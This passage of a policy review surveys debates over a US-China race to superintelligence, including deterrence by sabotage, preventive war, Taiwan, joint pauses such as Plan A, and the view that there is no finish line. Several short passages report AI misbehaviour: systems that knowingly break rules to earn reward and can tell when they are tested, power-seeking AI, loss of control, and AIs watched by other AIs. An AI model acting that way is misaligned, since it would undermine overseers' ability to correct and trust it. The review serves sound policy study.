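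Defenders of MAIM are right that the fear would exist without MAIM. Still, a doctrine can ease or worsen that fear. A rival that knows what would provoke an attack has a chance to stop, but when intelligence agencies and armed forces are told to prepare for sabotage, both sides have more attacks to fear. Which effect is stronger depends on whether talks and inspections are in place before the attack plans are.

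In early 2026, Mazarr proposed "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress, and make their societies harder to damage. He argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War, when nuclear peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, so that neither gained by striking first. He would therefore disperse and protect the data centres that Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave exposed.

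*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience, with AI systems and infrastructure that could survive an attack. The disagreement with MAIM is about how suddenly superintelligence would give one country an advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge over many steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single project threatens a rival's survival. If one project could produce dominance within months, making that project impossible to stop would terrify everyone else. Mazarr wrote before the faster progress that Amodei described in September, although faster progress is not the same as a sudden jump.

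The United States could also try to make its rivals less afraid of American AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern AI models, and changing how the government authorises the models' use. They accept that such promises would share the weakness of Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference, and that a later president may want different things.

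Patell and Guest think partial reassurance could still work, because an adversary would be uncertain about several things. Chinese leaders may not know whether AI can produce a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, or whether it would use the advantage to crush them. If they gave each of these even odds, assuming the earlier ones held, they would see a one in eight chance of disaster. Halving the odds they gave to the last would reduce that chance to one in sixteen. Hendrycks and Khoja reject this approach, saying that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances.

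### Whether states would go to war

Many historians and political scientists think states sometimes start wars because they expect to be weaker later. This is called preventive war, and the idea goes back to Thucydides, who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Spartan fear of Athens' growing power. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a leading one, 12 of which ended in war. But Britain let the United States overtake it peacefully, and the Soviet Union accepted its dissolution without a major war.

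Hendrycks and colleagues mention two nuclear precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did not attack in either case, but both show that fear of a rival's technology can make serious people consider extreme measures.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examined what would make leaders attack over AGI. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash's estimate of the danger at the low end of the debate and Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate at the high end. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for thinking an attack unlikely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not destroy a rival's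 programme, and bombing a nuclear-armed country over apparently harmless research would be extraordinarily dangerous.

These reasons could weaken as AI improves. Rendall and colleagues think leaders who saw a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They might do so even if the AI could not defeat their nuclear deterrent. The newsletter Import AI concludes from the RAND research that teaching politicians how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also make a preventive attack seem more reasonable.

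In an August 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes urged the US government to study espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes to stop China from reaching AGI first. Yet he also wrote that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power. His proposal resembles only half of MAIM, because it would threaten a Chinese bid without accepting that China could threaten an American one.

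A country with little AI of its own may have more reason to sabotage a rival's, because it cannot hope to catch up and would lose less if the victim retaliated against its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that Russia might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Efforts to hold China back could have the same effect. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion had become more likely. This was a rule of the game rather than evidence of what China would do, but it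 is plausible because China would have less to lose from a war that stopped Taiwan's chip production if it could no longer get those chips.

An attack on Taiwan could also damage American AI without hitting a data centre in the United States. This is a problem for MAIM, because Washington might not know whether China was trying to take the island, slow down American AI, or both. Delaney thinks that during a war over Taiwan, attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would also seem less outlandish. Making more chips in America, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would reduce the country's dependence on Taiwan, but new factories take years to build.

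### Whether faster would be safer

Most of these proposals would slow the approach to superintelligence. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that reaching AGI faster could make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. Shortening that period would give them fewer chances to misjudge one another.

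Kreps also expects AGI to help prevent crises. A government could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions might lead to war. If several countries used similar simulations, they might agree about the likely consequences of a move even if they wanted different things. She does not want governments to rush to build AGI in secret, and her argument depends on their being able to follow one another's progress through published tests, computing power and other visible signs.

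Her historical example is weaker than it looks. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. But the atomic bomb existed throughout those years, so its arrival did not end the danger. The arrival of AGI might not either, especially if governments expected superintelligence to follow.

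Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the danger is speed itself. Leading AI companies have said they may relax their safeguards if competitors do, and he notes that outside testers now often get only days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies once held models back for months. Faster competition could therefore make AI less reliable just as governments begin to depend on it in a crisis. Kreps admits that a country may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress while its rival stays silent. Unless that problem is solved, governments could get the speed she recommends without the openness meant to make it safe.

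## The case for holding back together

People who want a lead and people who want deterrence both expect governments to seek superintelligence. Supporters of joint restraint think a government that understood the dangers would rather nobody built it yet. If so, the United States and China could agree to wait out of self-interest, even if they dislike each other.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman published their paper a month after the US-China Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. They borrow two assumptions from people who want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals. The second is that governments know this and act rationally to survive. Without claiming that either assumption is true, they argue that anyone who believes both should expect a race to end badly,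 because the winner would have to get past three dangers in turn.

The first is war. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they expect China to consider attacking an American project before it is finished, perhaps with a limited strike that Chinese leaders hope won't escalate. The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't realise what was at stake, but then there would be no rival to race against. It could try to hide the project, but even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Or China might hold off because it thought it could still win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety. Better security doesn't help much, because stopping China from keeping up by stealing American research would give it more reason to attack.

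Another risk is that the state building the AI loses control of it. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's. AI would give one state a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene, and at that speed, methods for controlling weaker systems might stop working before anyone could replace them.

If the United States got through both dangers, it could still lose its democracy. The company, project leader or security officials in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also require speed and secrecy, so Congress and the public would have little chance to set limits beforehand.

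A president who wanted to rule without checks might see this last danger as a reason to race, and Katzke and Futerman's model leaves such a person out because it treats each state as a single actor. Their argument also doesn't apply to countries that want better AI for hospitals or factories. They accept that the United States can compete for a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

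### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman think an AI race is a trust game, in which both sides prefer joint restraint but each will race if it expects the other to. Many people instead see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so inspections could be far from perfect and still give enough assurance.

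An agreement has to meet a much higher standard in another example from their paper. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will build it. They would hold back only if an agreement made them more than 90 percent sure that China was holding back too. The example makes racing look better partly because it leaves out the risks of war and of a coup at home.

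The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore about how well a lone winner would do. If American leaders thought winning alone was worth 12 points instead of 2, they would race even if they were certain China had stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also explores how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

Katzke and Futerman say little about punishing cheats. They think the prospect of conflict with a rival "may be enforcement enough", so the agreement they propose would depend partly on the same fear of attack as MAIM.

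### A race without a prize

Rendall and colleagues also identify three dangers, but their argument holds even if superintelligence would not bring dominance. One danger is that the United States might lose, since at most one country can win. Another is war, which could start even if a country's fear of its rival were mistaken. The third is that a race could tempt governments to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent, and think automation might appeal most to weaker countries that were falling behind.

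The third danger is loss of control, which threatens every country no matter who wins the race. Developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, but different goals can produce the same behaviour, so an AI that does well in training may have a different goal from the one they intended. Rendall and colleagues note that current systems sometimes knowingly break rules to earn a reward, and can often tell when someone is testing them. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race would leave less time to solve these problems and make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work on them together.

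Even so, Rendall and colleagues have little faith in a ban, because they expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Joint safety research might succeed where limits fail, because no government wants its rival to lose control of an AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

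### What supporters propose

Proposals for restraint range from an indefinite ban to a one-month pause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. In January 2026, MacAskill wrote two proposals for Forethought, a research organisation, one for a global convention and the other for an AGI project that several countries would run together. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, released *AI 2040*, a scenario whose recommended course is called Plan A.

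| Proposal | Who must agree | What it limits | How long | What ends the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Unspecified, though supporters want a global ban | Development of superintelligence | Indefinitely | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support |
| Employees' letter | The US government, then other countries | Nothing yet; it seeks the means to slow automated AI development | Unspecified | Unspecified |
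| Plan A | The United States and China, then others | Chips, data centres and the abilities of new AI | Until about 2040 | Great confidence that AI is aligned |
| MacAskill's convention | The United States, then countries that want to attend | Frontier AI development | One month, perhaps longer | The end of the convention, unless its treaties set new limits |
| Joint project | The United States and eight allies | Frontier training outside the project | Until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever is sooner | A permanent agreement |

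The Statement is the simplest proposal. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from left and right, had signed it when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners had requested in 2023. The Statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or which research would count as developing superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an international agreement to fill in such details.

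The employees ask for much less. They want Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, in case the world needs them. Simon Willison, a software developer, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises their argument that no company or country can slow down alone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also discussed a need to slow down. The letter is good evidence that many people building these systems fear the pace and would accept coordination, but it doesn't commit any of them to slow down.

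### Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the project's Plan A, explains its terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Existing companies still train and sell AI there, but only up to a limit on its abilities, which both countries raise at the same time.

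AI improves quickly until the mid-2030s, when the governments halt its progress at about the level of the most brilliant people. They keep these systems in guarded data centres, where other AIs watch them for signs of trouble, and put billions of copies to work on alignment. They allow superintelligence in about 2040, only once they are very confident of the results.

*AI 2040* proposes a limit on the delay because any deal would probably weaken with time. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine had undermined it. Better chips and algorithms would also make a secret project easier. *AI 2040* also includes an alternative with a longer delay, called Plan S, and one of its authors said in the discussion of the scenario that it might be better than Plan A.

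China would have a reason to sign, because it is behind and the deal would turn the race into a tie. This answers Salib's warning that Beijing will never accept permanent second place. But a tie requires the United States to give up its lead, and the scenario assumes that Washington makes wise choices. China's behaviour, by contrast, is meant to be realistic, including its attempts to cheat. The plan is therefore more convincing about how a deal might work than about how an American president would come to want one.

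### A convention or a joint project

MacAskill's proposed convention would require less of the United States, which would promise in advance to pause frontier development for a month when an expert panel decided that an intelligence explosion was beginning. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal American models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and ways to protect democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers and police.

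A one-month pause would use up little of the United States' lead if that lead were 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates. MacAskill argues that the pause would also make theft or a pre-emptive attack less likely, because other countries would gain more by attending the convention. But he expects the United States would still make most of the decisions, and it might ignore the treaties once it had superintelligence. The pause would come too late if AI improved dramatically within days. MacAskill thinks an explosion over months or a few years is more likely, and would let the convention continue if a month wasn't enough.

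His other proposal would limit who may build AGI more than how fast they build it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, which several countries set up to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more companies to do frontier training for the project and ban other frontier training in their countries. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone, but decisions about the AI's goals or deployment would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders.

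The project might fund training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because he thinks a project far ahead of its competitors could stop at dangerous moments without being overtaken. This argument resembles the case for keeping democracies ahead and has the same weakness. China could join later, but until then it might see the project as a bid for dominance. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier and stricter proposal, combined a multinational AGI consortium with a worldwide cap on the compute used to train any AI.

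### Whether a pause helps the less scrupulous

If careful countries stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones may build superintelligence first. This is a good reason not to pause alone, and the employees' letter accepts it. A joint pause still has to work even if a government cheats. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a government using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The time estimate could be badly wrong if someone discovered a much more efficient way to train AI.

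For this reason, one critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion wanted to stop researchers from publishing their discoveries and allow only people with security clearance to see them. Another participant pointed out that the American and Chinese governments would then both know any dangerous new method and could use it in secret. One of the plan's authors objected that censorship would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* likewise favours openness, so that people can learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. Publication makes cheating by governments easier to notice but also gives new methods to everyone else, so it is safer while dangerous AI still needs a huge data centre.

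### What delay would cost

Superintelligence might cure diseases that kill millions of people, so delaying it could lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a quarter of these deaths (an invented figure), or 150 million over ten years. With roughly 8 billion people alive, a ten-year delay would still save lives on average if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about two percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 10 percent and thinks ten years could halve it should therefore want to wait, but someone who puts it at 1 percent should not, unless they also count future generations.

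Supporters of restraint reply that much of the benefit doesn't require superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says AI tools could help solve major problems while the ban lasts. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander goes further and expects Plan A's AI to cure cancer by 2035. He presents the alternative as an uncontrolled intelligence explosion a couple of years earlier.

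Alexander's reply holds only if AI as capable as the best scientists is safe enough to use. If it isn't, governments would have to stop sooner, so patients would wait longer. He also concedes that too long a delay would leave people exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI might help prevent, so he wants to wait decades at most.

### Whether the authority could turn oppressive

Some critics of Plan A called its chip tracking a "global panopticon". Alexander rejects that charge in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, a few factories make them, and most of the chips sit in giant data centres, so inspectors could watch those companies and leave everyone else's computers alone. That would no longer work if people could train dangerous AI on ordinary university equipment. Alexander admits that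 preventing such progress entirely might require measures that look authoritarian, which is another reason the plan is not meant to be permanent.

But Plan A would regulate much more than chips. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, America's would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. To prevent such a gap, both countries would confine the fastest AI-driven growth to zones that they monitored together. In about 2040, they would also give aligned AI the final say over nuclear weapons, so that no leader could use the weapons in a coup. If they were wrong that the AI was aligned, they might be unable to undo the mistake.

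A joint project could gain even more power. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar warn in Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. They want several democracies to share control. By their rough arithmetic, if each of four leaders has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and all four must agree, the chance falls to 0.16 percent. This assumes the leaders' ambitions are unrelated, but authoritarian movements often spread from one country to another.

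The United States might also try to take over the project, since half of the data centres would be on its territory. MacAskill would give the leaders of each founder a switch that could shut down the data centres, and divide the encrypted model weights among the founders. He would make the first agreement temporary so that members could design a better one with AGI's help. But whoever controlled the AI when the agreement expired would have a great advantage in negotiating the next one.

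Katzke and Futerman reply that a race could also produce a tyranny, with fewer checks on the winner. A treaty between two powers is less threatening than a joint project, because each power keeps its own government, army and AI companies, and can leave if the other abuses the treaty. The freedom to leave also makes the treaty more likely to collapse.

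## The case that there is no finish line

Some people expect AI to go on improving without any single event that settles the contest. They think rivals will copy most improvements within months, and a country will gain power from AI only as fast as its companies, hospitals and armed forces learn to use it. A country could then lead for a few years and later lose the lead, as countries have with other technologies. By contrast, people who want to win, deter or postpone superintelligence all treat its arrival as an event that could settle the contest. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that President Trump repeated his slogan about winning AI at the United Nations in September 2026 and extended it to "super intelligence".

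### Why no single model would settle it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most direct argument that there is no finish line in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, because nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion and the bomb changed the war at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AGI will be hard to recognize and that its effects won't be immediate. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some commentators called it AGI and others saw only a marginal improvement. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Nobody could establish that without trying AI in most kinds of work, which would take years.

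They also doubt that a country could keep its methods secret, because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI at private companies. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones, which supports this doubt. But Anthropic attributes much of their ability to keep up to distillation and to loopholes in export controls, which Washington could try to close.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. Capability is what the system can do when given a task, and power is what people allow it to change in the world. An AI might be able to plan a large medical experiment, but it can't perform one on patients unless people let it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the distinction mainly to argue that people can keep control of very capable AI, but it also matters for rivalry between countries, because a better model adds little to a country's strength until somebody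 uses it.

### How earlier technologies made countries powerful

Most of the historical evidence comes from *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a book by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. *Tomorrow’s Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) reviews the book. An older theory held that a country rises by being the first to dominate a new, fast-growing industry. Ding thinks this theory misses how general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, work. These technologies can improve almost every industry. Most of the gains come over decades, outside the industry that makes the technology, so they go mainly to the country that adopts it most widely.

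One of Ding's cases is the rivalry between the United States and Japan over computers. In the 1980s, Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips and led in consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan's economy to overtake theirs, as it should have under the older theory. But American businesses of all kinds adopted computers more widely, which required many people who could write software.

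Ding explained to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2024), an American think tank, why the United States had more software engineers than Japan. American universities set their own courses and adapted them to local employers' needs. Japan's education ministry tried to control how universities taught software engineering and concentrated effort in a few centres of excellence. Japan also had restrictive immigration rules, while the United States attracted programmers from all over the world.

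The case shows that a country can dominate an important new industry and still fall short. It is weaker evidence that invention matters little, because Americans had also invented much of the computing technology they adopted. The Soviet Union is a better test. It launched the first satellite, and by 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. Yet the United States built far more of its economy on satellites. Ding attributes this to Soviet firms, which could meet production targets but had little reason of their own to adopt new technology. He also cites research finding that the number of books published about a technology predicted long-term productivity growth better than patents or research spending did.

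However, the Soviet Union remained a military superpower despite adopting new technology poorly. Ding's theory doesn't rule this out. He said on a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a European trade policy think tank, that his book tries to explain how technology gave Britain economic leadership, not everything that made it a great power. Applying the theory to the contest over AI means assuming that economic strength eventually turns into other kinds. Schneider and Hauser (2023) headed their interview with Ding, *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, with a line calling economic power the "most fungible" currency. The assumption is reasonable over decades, but a country that expects an attack next year can't wait for productivity to rise.

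### Which country is spreading AI faster

In the 2024 interview, Ding said China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning it was close to the United States in AI research but well behind in adopting earlier tools such as cloud computing and industrial software. He also roughly estimated how many universities could train an ordinary AI engineer by counting those where at least one researcher had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021. The United States had 159 and China had 29.

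Ding was therefore confident that the United States would win what he called a marathon. He opposed a "Fortress America" policy of keeping discoveries inside the country, and wanted the country to spend more on training engineers, including at community colleges. He also warned that export controls could succeed too well, because a China whose long boom was ending might be more dangerous than a stable one.

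In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin agrees that adoption matters but thinks China is doing better at it. Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, points to ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, with more than 100 million daily users, and Alibaba's Qwen models, with over 700 million downloads. China also installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots, and its companies charge about a tenth of American prices for models he considers nearly as good.

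Price matters especially in poorer countries. Munga (2026) argues in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that Washington is neglecting the contest to spread AI, and that African developers choose models for practical reasons such as affordability and access. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress to both industry constraints and Beijing's policies.

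Neither man's figures settle the question. Ding's are five years old and measure the ability to train engineers. Graylin's measure use but don't show whether it makes anyone more productive. Anthropic says businesses have been slower to adopt China's freely downloadable models than the best closed ones.

### Transformative but slow

Kapoor and Narayanan have long accepted that AI could change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026), announces a new research organisation called STABL. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how soon it transforms society will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change.

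Kapoor and colleagues want to take seriously both AI's potential and the obstacles to using it, which is the missing quadrant on a chart of attitudes to the two. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues think some of the industry's fiercest critics share this assumption, since those critics try to keep society safe mainly by slowing the technology. Other people treat today's professions and rules as fixed and try to fit AI around them.

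Medicine is their example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because regulators and doctors need to know a drug is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug now takes three years to discover and seven to test. AI that made discovery ten times faster would cut the total to 7.3 years, and AI that made it a hundred times faster would cut it to just over seven. The country with the better AI would get the drug only about three months sooner. If its rival found a safe way to shorten trials to five years, the rival would get the drug more than a year and a half before the country with the better AI.

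Kapoor and colleagues would start with such obstacles, studying whether computer simulation could replace some drug tests and how regulators might change their procedures. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want societies to become more resilient to misuse and accidents instead of relying on alignment alone. If they are right, a government worried about its rival could gain as much by reforming its own institutions as by paying for a bigger training run.

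### What it means to lead in AI

People who talk about a "lead in AI" usually don't say which abilities they mean. Bauschard points out that different countries can lead in cyberattack, cyberdefence, robotics, scientific discovery and the use of AI at work. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard would ask whether a claimed advantage works outside a test, whether it is large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether it will outlast the next model release. If Chinese AI could break into American weapons systems and American defenders could neither detect the intrusion nor recover from it, China would have a serious advantage regardless of how its models ranked.

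A lead in models also has to be turned into power, and an army needs equipment, trained people and permission before it can use the software. Graylin reports that approving a model for sensitive American military work can take more than 12 months, and he cites reports that officers planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. CAISI put the best Chinese model it tested about eight months behind. If Chinese forces could adopt their models almost at once, an American lead of that size would disappear before the American model was approved.

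Anthropic expects much less delay. *2028* predicts that a government with a new AI ability in targeting or drone swarms could field it "in weeks, not years". This is more plausible for software that runs on existing equipment than for a new kind of drone. A government at war can also shorten its approval process, and Graylin himself thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays than American ones.

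Anthropic argues in a paper that the United States should stay ahead, but warns that the word "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". It expects a continuing contest over the values and rules of a world with powerful AI. It also calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, because it thinks an advantage in compute compounds. A company with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods and use its improved models to find still more. So even people who reject the idea of a finish line may think the next two years will matter far more than the ten after.

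### If AI can do the adopting

Ding says the main objection he hears from people in national security is that AI, unlike electricity, might design better versions of itself and train people to install them. They imagine an intelligence explosion that gives one country "an army of a hundred million programmers" for cyberattacks. He doesn't claim to have refuted them. He bases his forecast on similar technologies in the past, while they base theirs on what is happening inside AI companies, and he thinks governments should hear both.

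In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that automating AI research, rather than every job, would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. The resulting superintelligence could then solve robotics and transform other industries. Discoveries usually become harder to find as a field advances, but Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from evidence on past progress in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that automated research could overcome this obstacle. Progress would speed up if each improvement in AI added more research ability than the next improvement required. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this but concede that they may be wrong. They want early warning of self-improvement, although they would still expect most of society to adopt the results slowly.

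*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI could not yet run its own research. Kirgis and colleagues took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents did all the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. The researchers who wrote the two papers scored the results two and one out of six and rejected both.

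The study is small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. It mainly used Claude Opus 4.8 and repeated one test on GPT-5.6 Sol, and companies have since released more capable models. Still, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a similar pattern inside the company. Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but was far worse than them at choosing goals. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. Supporters of the explosion view can reply that AI was recently poor at the checkable tasks too.

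The other half of the objection concerns workers. In Ding's theory, a shortage of engineers slows adoption, so it matters that the United States has more universities able to train them. If AI could do an ordinary engineer's job, a country could fill the shortage by running more copies, up to the limit set by its chips. This would favour the United States. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027.

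AI adoption can be very fast when few people have to approve it, as in software. With early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. They already had the engineers, and they could change their own code without asking a regulator. Hospitals and armies have much less freedom to make changes, and having more AI engineers would not by itself fix that.

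But a government can use AI against a rival before the technology has spread through its whole economy. A single intelligence agency could attack foreign networks with a model that the country's hospitals were still deciding whether to buy. Ding's history of productivity is therefore good evidence that one breakthrough wouldn't decide the economic contest, but much weaker evidence about a sudden military contest.

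## Whether Washington and Beijing are racing to superintelligence

Each view of the contest depends partly on a guess about what the two governments want. Aschenbrenner expects China's leaders to realize how important AGI is and then do everything they can to get it first. Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage an American project that comes too close to succeeding. If those leaders mainly want AI for factories and hospitals, the United States may be taking great risks to beat a rival with a different goal. If they want superintelligence but leave it out of their public plans, an American slowdown could give them the lead.

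### What China says it wants

China's main statement of AI policy is the AI+ initiative, which its cabinet, the State Council, issued in August 2025. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a forthcoming academic paper, says the document never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it aims to spread a technology to as many industries as possible, above all to help the economy and cope with demographic change. Its targets are for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, which China could achieve with AI far short of superintelligence.

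Other official statements have a similar emphasis. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which is close to Ding's view of AI as a general-purpose technology. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Those political goals can include surveillance and censorship, so this approach is not necessarily harmless. But the government can get what it wants from AI without being the first to build a superintelligence.

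China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, is harder to interpret. It says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may only mean AI that is useful in many industries. According to Transformer, the cautious wording shows that Beijing hasn't committed to any particular approach. Still, a government with no interest in AGI would not have needed to include it in the plan.

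China also wants a larger say in international AI rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that President Xi Jinping has called for a governance framework among developing countries and presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI.

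These proposals suit China's interests. Many developing countries use cheap Chinese models and have little reason to support American restrictions on the technology, so China can expect more sympathy at the United Nations than in talks among rich democracies. Calling for global governance also doesn't commit Beijing to limiting its own companies.

### Beijing's reply to Amodei

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a slowdown in an essay, asking for Chinese cooperation on pacing AI and for tighter limits on the chips China can buy. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together.

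Chinese commentators focused on the limits. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology policy observer Xiang Ligang said it was contradictory to call China's cooperation necessary while trying to widen America's lead over China. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, described a commercial motive. He said that if people believe AI will decide national security or the future of civilisation, they start to see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business, which raises its value.

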